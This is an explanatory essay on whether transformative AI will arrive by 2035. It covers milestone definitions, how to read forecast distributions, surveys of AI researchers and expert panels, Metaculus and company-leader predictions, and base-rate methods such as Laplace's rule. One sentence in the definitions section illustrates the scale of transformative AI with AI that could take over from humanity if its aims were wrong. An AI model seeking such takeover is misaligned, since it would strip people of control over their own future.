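# Will Transformative AI Arrive by 2035? The Evidence, and What 90% Confidence Would Require

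## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is read

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some forecasters, AI researchers and heads of AI companies expect AI of this kind within two or three years, while others expect it only after decades. The end of 2035, nine years from December 2026, is a useful date to debate because it falls between those expectations.

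Ten years ago, 2035 would have looked very early for transformative AI. In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025), Helen Toner recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years, while people with "long timelines" replied that nothing pointed to it in the next 30. In 2016, one writer spent 8,500 words defending the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was above 10%. Since then, the philosopher Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), many staunch defenders of long timelines have come down to 10 or 20 years, which puts 2035 near the early end of what they expect. The shift may be narrower than it looks to people in the field. One reader of Toner's essay objected that it had happened mainly in tech circles, and said that when someone recently asked a room of computational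 physicists whether AI would soon replace them, they laughed and said not in their lifetimes.

### The milestones

Most forecasters date something narrower than transformative AI. The milestones below run roughly from easier to harder, and the easiest concern AI research itself.

An Automated Coder is an AI that takes over programming. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough that the leading AI company, if it had to give up either its human programmers or AI help with coding, would give up the programmers. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also limits the AI to 5% of the company's computing power.

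With an Automated Coder, people still decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher has that skill too, at the level of the best human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This standard is harder to meet than the one for coding, where the AI has to beat only the company's existing engineers.

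Top-expert-level AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. The AI Futures Project calls it TED-AI, for "Top-human-Expert-Dominating". To make this definition measurable, the project added a test. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to automate all these jobs at once, because there might not be enough computers, but it must be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

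A well-known forecasting question from 2023 sets a slightly higher threshold, at AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This excludes physical work and any jobs created later. The last few per cent may well include the most unusual and demanding jobs, so going from 95% to 99% could be harder than it sounds.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers physical work such as plumbing and surgery as well as desk work. Surveys of AI researchers define it as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A robot that lays bricks perfectly but costs ten times a bricklayer's wage would not meet this definition. Full automation of labour, a separate question in the same surveys, is the point at which all human occupations are fully automatable.

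Transformative AI comes last in this list, but its place is the least certain because the term is defined by an effect rather than an ability. Forethought's essay illustrates the scale with AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, an influential 2021 summary of the evidence, defined it only as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". Automated researchers in a few data centres might double the rate of progress long before any machine can do manual work such as plumbing. The doubling might also come long after AI is capable of producing it, if firms and governments are slow to change.

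AGI is a looser term than any of these, and people test for it differently. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a long-running AGI question with four conditions, including one on robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, finds this definition both too strict and too loose. It may be too strict because robots lag behind other AI, so AI could be doing remote jobs before all four conditions are met. But the conditions don't require long independent projects or new scientific insight, so a system could also meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but hard to locate once you are in the haze. By early 2026, an article in *Nature* was arguing that existing systems qualify.

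### Same beliefs, different dates

Suppose an engineer and an economist both expect AI to match top experts at desk work in 2032, and both expect robots, regulators and slow-moving firms to delay the transformation of the economy until 2060. If someone asks them when AI will "arrive", the engineer answers 2032, meaning top-expert-level AI, and the economist answers 2060, meaning transformative AI. Evidence about AI could not settle this apparent disagreement, because they differ only in what they mean by "arrive".

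Katja Grace and colleagues found such a gap when they surveyed AI researchers in 2023. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues say the 69-year gap arises because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That explanation fits the survey's wording badly, because an occupation can be automatable while people still do it. 80,000 Hours finds the gap puzzling because occupations are bundles of tasks. It suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought the questions through. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the milestones, and some is probably noise.

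A forecast date may refer to what AI can do, to what organisations use it for, or to how far society has changed as a result. Sarma and colleagues separate forecasts in this way, but they caution that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions after agreeing on definitions. They disagree partly about how far apart the milestones lie. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to build better AI so fast that top-expert-level AI follows quickly. If he is right, it hardly matters which of the two a forecast refers to, but it matters a great deal if the later steps take decades.

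### Reading a timeline

A timeline, in the technical sense, is a probability distribution over the date when a milestone is reached. The forecaster divides 100% among the years in which the milestone might be reached and usually reserves some for "never". The following timeline is an invented example.

| Period | Probability that the milestone arrives in this period | Cumulative probability by the end of it |
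|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 22% |
| 2030 | 8% | 30% |
| 2031 | 6% | 36% |
| 2032 | 5% | 41% |
| 2033 | 4% | 45% |
| 2034 | 3% | 48% |
| 2035 | 3% | 51% |
| 2036–2050 | 24% | 75% |
| 2051–2075 | 15% | 90% |
| After 2075, or never | 10% | |

The cumulative column gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of each period. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2029, but this forecaster gives only a 22% chance of arrival by the end of that year. The cumulative probability reaches 50% in 2035, which is the median date, and 90% in 2075. The 80% interval runs from the date at which the cumulative probability passes 10% to the date at which it passes 90%, which here is 2028 to 2075. The forecaster gives a one-in-five chance that the milestone falls outside those 47 years.

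The distribution is skewed to the right because arrival cannot come earlier than tomorrow but could be decades away. Ord shows that the timelines of several prominent forecasters all have this shape, stretched by different amounts, and argues that a single year misrepresents every one of them. For example, many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. By the time Kokotajlo and his co-authors were writing it, his median was no longer 2027, and the year had become an illustrative early case.

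A skewed timeline also lets two people describe the same numbers accurately in ways that sound opposed. Using the table, a campaigner for urgent preparation can say that the invented forecaster sees a better than one-in-five chance of arrival within three years, while a sceptic can say that the same forecaster sees a 59% chance of the wait lasting beyond 2032.

Some forecasters publish only a few points from the cumulative column. Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Those figures are now old, but they show that a forecast can have a median within forty years and still not reach 90% by the end of the century.

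Unlike the middle column of the table, the annual chance is the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The table assigns 3% to 2035 and 48% to the years before it. If the milestone has not arrived by the start of 2035, 52% of the probability remains, so the annual chance for 2035 is 3 divided by 52, or just under 6%. The forecast dates move later for the same reason. If 2029 ends without the milestone and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the 22% assigned to the years up to then drops out, the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 falls from 51% to 37% (29 divided by 78), and the median moves to about 2040.

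### Three meanings of "90% confidence"

People who claim 90% confidence about AI and 2035 may mean that the milestone will arrive by then, which requires the table's cumulative figure for 2035 to be at least 90%. They may mean that it will not arrive by then, which requires the same figure to be at most 10%. Or they may be giving a range of dates that they think has a 90% chance of including the milestone's arrival, commonly from the 5% date to the 95% date.

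A forecaster can give a 90% range and still be almost undecided about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035. The invented forecaster's 90% range begins in 2028 and ends after 2075, or has no end if the forecaster gives "never" a probability above 5%. The same forecaster gives a 51% chance of arrival by the end of 2035, which is almost as far as possible from 90% confidence that it will or won't arrive by then.

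A small change in a high probability can be a large proportional change in the chance that the event won't happen. The AI Futures Project's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, records that Halstead judged a model's figure of nearly 90% for an Automated Coder by January 2035 too confident and lowered it to 80%. That roughly doubled the chance of non-arrival by that date, from about one in ten to one in five.

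How much to trust a forecaster's 90% depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, nine in ten of the claims they give 90% come true. If 2035 passes without the milestone, a forecaster who gave it 90% may have been overconfident, or may have been well calibrated and this was one of the one in ten claims that fail. Telling which requires a long record of similar forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no such record.

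### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Some forecasts are about what will happen in the world, whatever the cause, while others are about what would happen if nobody deliberately held AI back. Readers often treat the two as the same, and until recently so did some forecasters. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had been unclear about which it meant. Its supplementary notes implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed that there would be none. Since then, its forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues also assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

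Forecasts can also depend on other conditions. The analysis by Sarma and colleagues largely assumes that current trends in investment and improvement will continue, so it leaves out a credit squeeze, a technical plateau, public backlash and regulation. The less likely a forecast's condition is to hold, the less informative the forecast is about what will actually happen by 2035.

To turn a conditional probability into an unconditional one, a forecaster needs two more numbers, the chance of a slowdown and the chance of arrival in spite of it:

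P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

A forecaster might give a 90% chance of arrival by the end of 2035 if nobody intervenes, a 25% chance of a serious slowdown, and a 50% chance of arrival by that date despite a slowdown. Their overall probability that the milestone will actually arrive by then is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 80%. A possible slowdown should make someone who doubts that the milestone will arrive by 2035 more confident, since it is one more reason to expect it later.

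Forecasts may affect the chance of a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments took that advice and no such system appeared in 2027, nobody would learn whether the conditional forecast had been right.

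## What researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect

Nobody has a track record of predicting when inventions like AGI will arrive, but the people whose forecasts get the most attention have related expertise. AI researchers know the technology, experienced forecasters have done well on shorter-range questions, and the heads of AI companies see new systems first. The probabilities these people give for advanced AI by the end of 2035 range from under 10% to near certainty. Much of that variation comes from how the question was worded and who chose to answer it.

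### AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The survey team tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered each person $50. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions, so the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from 1,714 people and the forecast for full automation of labour from 774.

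Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Respondents had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. For HLMI, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, compared with 2029 and 2060 in the survey a year earlier. The 50% date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but it then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT came out in between.

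Researchers' forecasts have not always moved in the same direction. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported that they had resurveyed people from the 2016 survey in 2019. The group's median forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small enough that this could be chance. No later survey on the scale of the 2023 one had appeared by early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues still cited it as the most recent, so the standard figure for what AI researchers think is three years old.

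The 2023 survey also shows how much the answers depend on the question. The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour was 69 years, after 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it isn't random scatter. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they asked the two questions differently. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue undisturbed. They first asked the other group about four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, then asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and only then asked about all jobs. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for full automation.

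One rough check supports the earlier HLMI date. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At a constant rate, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042, and most respondents said that progress had been speeding up. Other answers suggest a later date. 80,000 Hours notes that respondents gave a median chance of only 10% that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. HLMI would include that job, yet the HLMI forecast reaches 50% just four years later.

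The format of a question can change the forecast date by many years. For HLMI, half the respondents estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The median was 34 years away (2057) in the first format and 17 years away (2040) in the second. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap. The gap was also larger than the change in forecasts over the year in which ChatGPT appeared.

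The averaged HLMI forecast passes 25% in about 2032 and 50% in 2047, which implies a chance of about 30% by 2035. The forecast for full automation of labour doesn't reach 10% until 2037. Readers could therefore cite this survey either for a 30% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2035 or for 90% confidence that they won't be able to do every job by then.

### A standing panel of experts

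Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

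The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system can cost at most five times as much as human labour. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI because it doesn't require robots and allows the AI to cost more than a person. It is still demanding, because a system that falls short in even one of these occupations does not qualify.

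Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert put it at 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, but gave a 50% chance slightly earlier, by 2047, on the same assumption.

The experts' median date for AGI, 2050, leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance means multiplying each probability by 0.8, which gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a median of around 2057. If the chance grows evenly between the survey and the end of 2039, it reaches about 14% by the end of 2035. If it grows slowly at first, it is lower, so the panel's answers imply roughly 10% to 15% by the end of 2035.

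These products are approximate because each figure is the median of a separate list of answers. Imagine a panel of three people:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Ben | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Cai | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the median of the panelists' own overall chances is 12.5%, and the average is about 26%. The real panel's 20% could be too high or too low for the same reason.

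Panelists in the same wave also answered a question closer to transformative AI. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of historic technologies that places the industrial revolution among the "technologies of the millennium". On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach that level or the one above it, and superforecasters gave just under 32%. The experts' 35% is oddly high compared with the 20% that their answers imply for AGI by 2039. Some panelists may think AI can transform society while still failing at a few desk jobs. The gap also exists partly because the 35% is an average, which a few very high answers can raise without moving a median.

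Asking whether the panel will *agree* that AGI exists adds another complication, because a forecast of the panel's votes can be mistaken for the probability of the event, as happened with an earlier question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the experts had been asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the two numbers can differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expert's best guess for the vote share is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

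The institute corrected the wording, so the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepted the other findings but argued that rewording can't fix this result, because nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. In a comment on the post, Yarrow Bouchard also objected to the scenarios, because even the "slow" one had household robots loading dishwashers by 2030, which may have made fast progress seem normal.

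The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the first problem because it asks for a probability, but it still asks panelists to forecast opinion. Panelists who expect their colleagues to be slow to concede that AGI has arrived should give a later date than they would for AGI itself, and the published figures don't show how many did.

### Forecasters

The best-known public forecast is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), to which about 1,800 people have contributed. To count as general AI, a single system must meet several conditions. The first is a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and try hard to expose it as a machine, according to Manifold's copy of the question. The system must also show expertise in many subjects, pass other difficult tests and have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car from instructions,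 according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away. During one later twelve-month period it moved from mid-2057 to October 2031. It has since been much steadier. It was July 2032 in August 2025, June 2033 in late October 2025 and September 2032 in mid-March 2026. The March figure comes from a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. The October 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance by October 2028 and a 75% chance by June 2045, which implies a 55% to 60% chance by the end of 2035.

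Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters with a very strong record, published a forecast in January 2023 that people still quote. Eight members estimated when an AI could pass a demanding Turing test against a well-informed person with access to experts. On average, they gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their individual dates averaged 2041 for a 50% chance and 2164 for a 90% chance.

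Six of the eight people had medians before 2040, but two later medians, 2050 and 2060, pulled the average up to 2041. The 2164 average covers only six people, because the other two thought the probability would never reach 90%, given the risk that a catastrophe would come first. Nobody in the group was close to 90% confident either way about 2035. The most sceptical already gave a 20% chance by 2030, and the earliest date at which anyone reached 90% was 2075.

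Less specialised superforecasters were much more cautious at about the same time. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 of them, in a 2022 tournament, gave a median 25% chance of AI meeting the Metaculus definition by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT was released. By 2026 the superforecasters on the expert panel were no more cautious than the experts, and they were less cautious on one technical question. It asked when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

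In *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts separately when AI will be able to do knowledge-work jobs and when it will actually do them. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of these jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives only a 25% chance that AI will go from that point to actually doing half of those jobs in less than three years, and a 50% chance that it will do so in less than ten. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 but AI doesn't do most jobs until the late 2030s. Someone can therefore think AGI is slightly more likely than not by 2035 and still expect most people to be in work that year.

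### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies have given the earliest dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical assessment from Redwood Research, describes Anthropic as the only AI company its writer knows of with an official date.

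Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably come during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and put the chance that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that AGI was "probably three to five years" away, a range that ends in 2030. In August of that year he said five to ten years, possibly at the lower end, which extends the range to 2035.

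Apart from Musk's, these statements don't include probabilities, so we can't infer one for 2035. A leader who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2029 might put the chance of it arriving by 2035 at 95%, or at 75% because the wait could be long if the current approach fails.

Company leaders raise money on the promise of advanced AI, and they would be unlikely to run these companies if they thought it was far off. 80,000 Hours treats both as reasons to discount their forecasts, but adds that they know the most about the next generation of models and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if too optimistic. It guesses that progress will be slower than they say, perhaps by only a few years. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that company heads keep revising their predictions so that the breakthrough is always the same number of years away. This is a fair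 worry about predictions like "five to ten years", which can be repeated every year, but less so about Anthropic's, which names a date that will soon pass.

Not everyone inside the companies shares their leaders' confidence. A senior employee at one of them told the host of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) that events in 2025 had led them to expect AGI later than before. Models trained to reason had become much better at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but this hadn't enabled them to book a flight or organise an event. By January 2026, many people thought newer systems, such as Claude Opus 4.5, were starting to overcome that weakness.

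### The forecasts side by side

The figures in the last column of this table are rough because they come from drawing a straight line between the nearest published points, or from the reasoning above.

| Who, and when | Milestone | Published points | Implied chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Just under 10% |
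| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 | 10–15% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Metaculus definition | 25% by 2048 | Well under 25% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | 25% by about 2032, 50% by 2047 | About 30% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Demanding Turing test | 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041 | About 40% |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Just over 50% |
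| Metaculus, October 2025 | Metaculus definition | 50% by June 2033, 75% by June 2045 | 55–60% |

Differences in definition explain less of this spread than one might expect. The Metaculus definition requires robotics and the expert panel's doesn't, yet Metaculus users give a probability about four times as high. The superforecasters of 2022 also used the Metaculus definition, but their figure is near the other end of the table. The three years between those two forecasts explain some of the difference. Timing can't explain the expert panel's much lower figure, though, because the panel answered after the Metaculus users did.

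The older rows also assign some probability to years that have already passed. The HLMI forecast put nearly 10% on the period up to now, and HLMI has not arrived. Removing that share, as the previous section did for the invented forecaster, lowers the figure for 2035 from about 30% to a little under 25%. But the researchers who gave those answers have since seen three years of AI progress, which may well have raised their estimates. Every group in the table answered by May 2026, six months before Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027.

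### Who answers, and what they know

The people most interested in AI tend to give earlier dates and are also more likely to take part in forecasts about it. An early survey by Müller and Bostrom had 170 respondents, of whom 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the field's most cited authors. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, observed that the AGI group had been the most eager to respond, and that people who work on AGI might be predisposed to expect it soon. Metaculus and Samotsvety have a similar problem, which Samotsvety acknowledged in its forecast. This kind of selection makes a group unrepresentative but not necessarily wrong. Some people may expect AGI soon because they are enthusiasts, while others may have become interested because they found the evidence convincing.

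Grace and colleagues worked hardest to avoid the problem. Their invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they compared a sample of people who responded with a sample who hadn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to reply. Neither imbalance seems to have mattered much, since most such characteristics had no clear relation to the dates people gave. However, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample. But most of the forecasts came from people who had not given the subject much thought, in a survey that took about 16 minutes.

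Knowing how AI works is a different skill from forecasting it. A researcher can publish for years on one kind of algorithm without following trends across the field, let alone investment or chip supply. Grace and colleagues make this point about their own respondents, and cite research in which subject experts forecast poorly. Superforecasters have shown skill at forecasting, but on other questions. Samotsvety notes that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Success on those questions may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented technology nine years ahead.

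Members of the expert panel disagreed widely, but there were few significant differences between professions. In the panel's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in about 8% of comparisons, not far above the 5% that chance alone would produce. If one kind of expertise gave a much clearer view, these groups should have disagreed more.

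Separate forecasts may also agree partly because forecasters read and influence one another. Alexander says that *My AI Opinions* mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's dates and sides with Eli Lifland where the project's members disagree. Lifland also contributed to Samotsvety's forecast, so these three forecasts together are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

A group's average can be far from what any of its members believes. If half of a group gives a 5% chance of HLMI by 2035 and the other half gives 95%, the average is 50%, although every member is 95% confident that it will or that it won't arrive by then. The figures for AI researchers average the views of people whose predicted dates range from the next few years to centuries away. They show that the field as a whole is not 90% confident either way about 2035. Some individual researchers are that confident,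 in one direction or the other, and whether they have good grounds depends on their evidence.

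## Base rates: what history alone would suggest

Most of these forecasters had current AI systems in mind. A forecaster can also ignore current AI and ask only how long people have been trying to build AGI and how long similar inventions have taken. Forecasters call this the outside view. It produces a prior, a starting probability that they can raise or lower as they look at more specific evidence.

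Tom Davidson took this approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. Once a year this person learns how many researchers the field has, how much computing power it uses, and that nobody has built AGI yet. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

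### Laplace's rule

The simplest answer uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It starts by assuming that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for that chance.

To derive the rule, pick a random number between 0 and 1 to stand for the unknown annual chance. Then pick another random number for each year, and say that AGI arrives in the first year whose number is lower than the original one. AGI fails to arrive in n years only if the original number is the lowest of all n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of n failures is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the probability of n + m failures is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second probability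 by the first gives the chance that m more years will fail after n have failed, so:

P(AGI within m more years, after n failed years) = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Seventy years have passed without AGI since 1956, and nine remain until the end of 2035. The rule gives a probability of 1 − 71/80, or about 11%, that AGI arrives by then.

Seventy years of failure have lowered the estimate that Laplace's rule gives for AGI, but it started far too high. Before any failures, the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Nobody who knew how long ambitious research takes should have believed that in 1956. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson notes that the rule would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

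The answer can also depend on how we divide up time. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next ten years at 33% if each trial is a decade but 48% if each trial is a year. They propose a formula that works for any unit, in which the chance of an event in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1 − 1/(1 + t/T). For AGI this also gives 11%, so the choice of unit hardly matters after 70 years. But the formula is as optimistic as Laplace's, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that it gives poor guidance about events we already have reason to expect will take a long time.

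Oddly, Laplace's rule also assigns zero probability to a pattern continuing forever, a property that *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses in general terms. The rule therefore treats the eventual arrival of AGI as certain.

### A more realistic starting point

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces its 50% first-trial probability with a lower one, which he chooses by looking at history. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance within the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule.

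To choose N, Davidson uses reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. His optimistic estimate of the first-trial probability from this class is 1/50, but his conservative estimate is 1/300 because a list of successes makes research look easier than it is. Technologies that transform work and society are much rarer. Davidson counts two such changes, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions, and gives more weight to years in which technology advanced faster. This class suggests that the first-trial probability should be below 1/130.

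The best data concern famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year, but Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. He also checks that his method wouldn't predict an implausible number of breakthroughs in other fields, and this check suggests an upper limit of 1 in 100. He settles on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and stresses that others could reasonably choose differently.

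The table applies his formula to the nine years from the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | Years until a 50% chance, as seen from 1956 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 11% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 7% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 5% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 2.4% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 0.8% |

Every row uses the same history, so the estimates differ only because of how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried to build it. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 70 failures lower the annual chance only to 1/370, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would find 70 years of failure unsurprising. Researchers' lack of success since 1956 is a good reason to doubt Laplace's optimistic starting point, but it can't by itself justify a figure as low as 1%.

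### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research now involves far more people and computers than a year in the 1960s did, so Davidson also tried counting trials by effort. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, so he treated each 4% increase in the number of AI researchers as one trial. The best figures he could find suggested growth of 11% a year, or nearly three trials a year. This raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting growth in the computation used for the largest AI systems raised it to 15%. In the simplest version of that count, each 20% increase is one trial.

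Davidson then combined the methods. He gave initial weights of 30% each to counting years, researchers and computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible, then reduced the weight of any method that had strongly predicted AGI by 2020. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a low of 1% and a high of 18%. The chance reaches 28% if one counts computation, starts the count in 2000 and makes aggressive assumptions about everything else.

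Those estimates are now out of date. Davidson calculated that his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, but he used growth forecasts from 2020, and faster growth means more trials. The next table uses the simple version of his method with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The growth rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much they affect the result.

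| What counts as a trial | Assumed growth | Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| A year | None needed | 2.4% |
| 4% more researchers | 11% a year throughout | 5% |
| 4% more researchers | 21% a year from 2020 | 9% |
| 20% more computation | Quadruples yearly to 2026, then doubles yearly | 6% |
| 20% more computation | Quadruples yearly from 2020 to 2035 | 11% |

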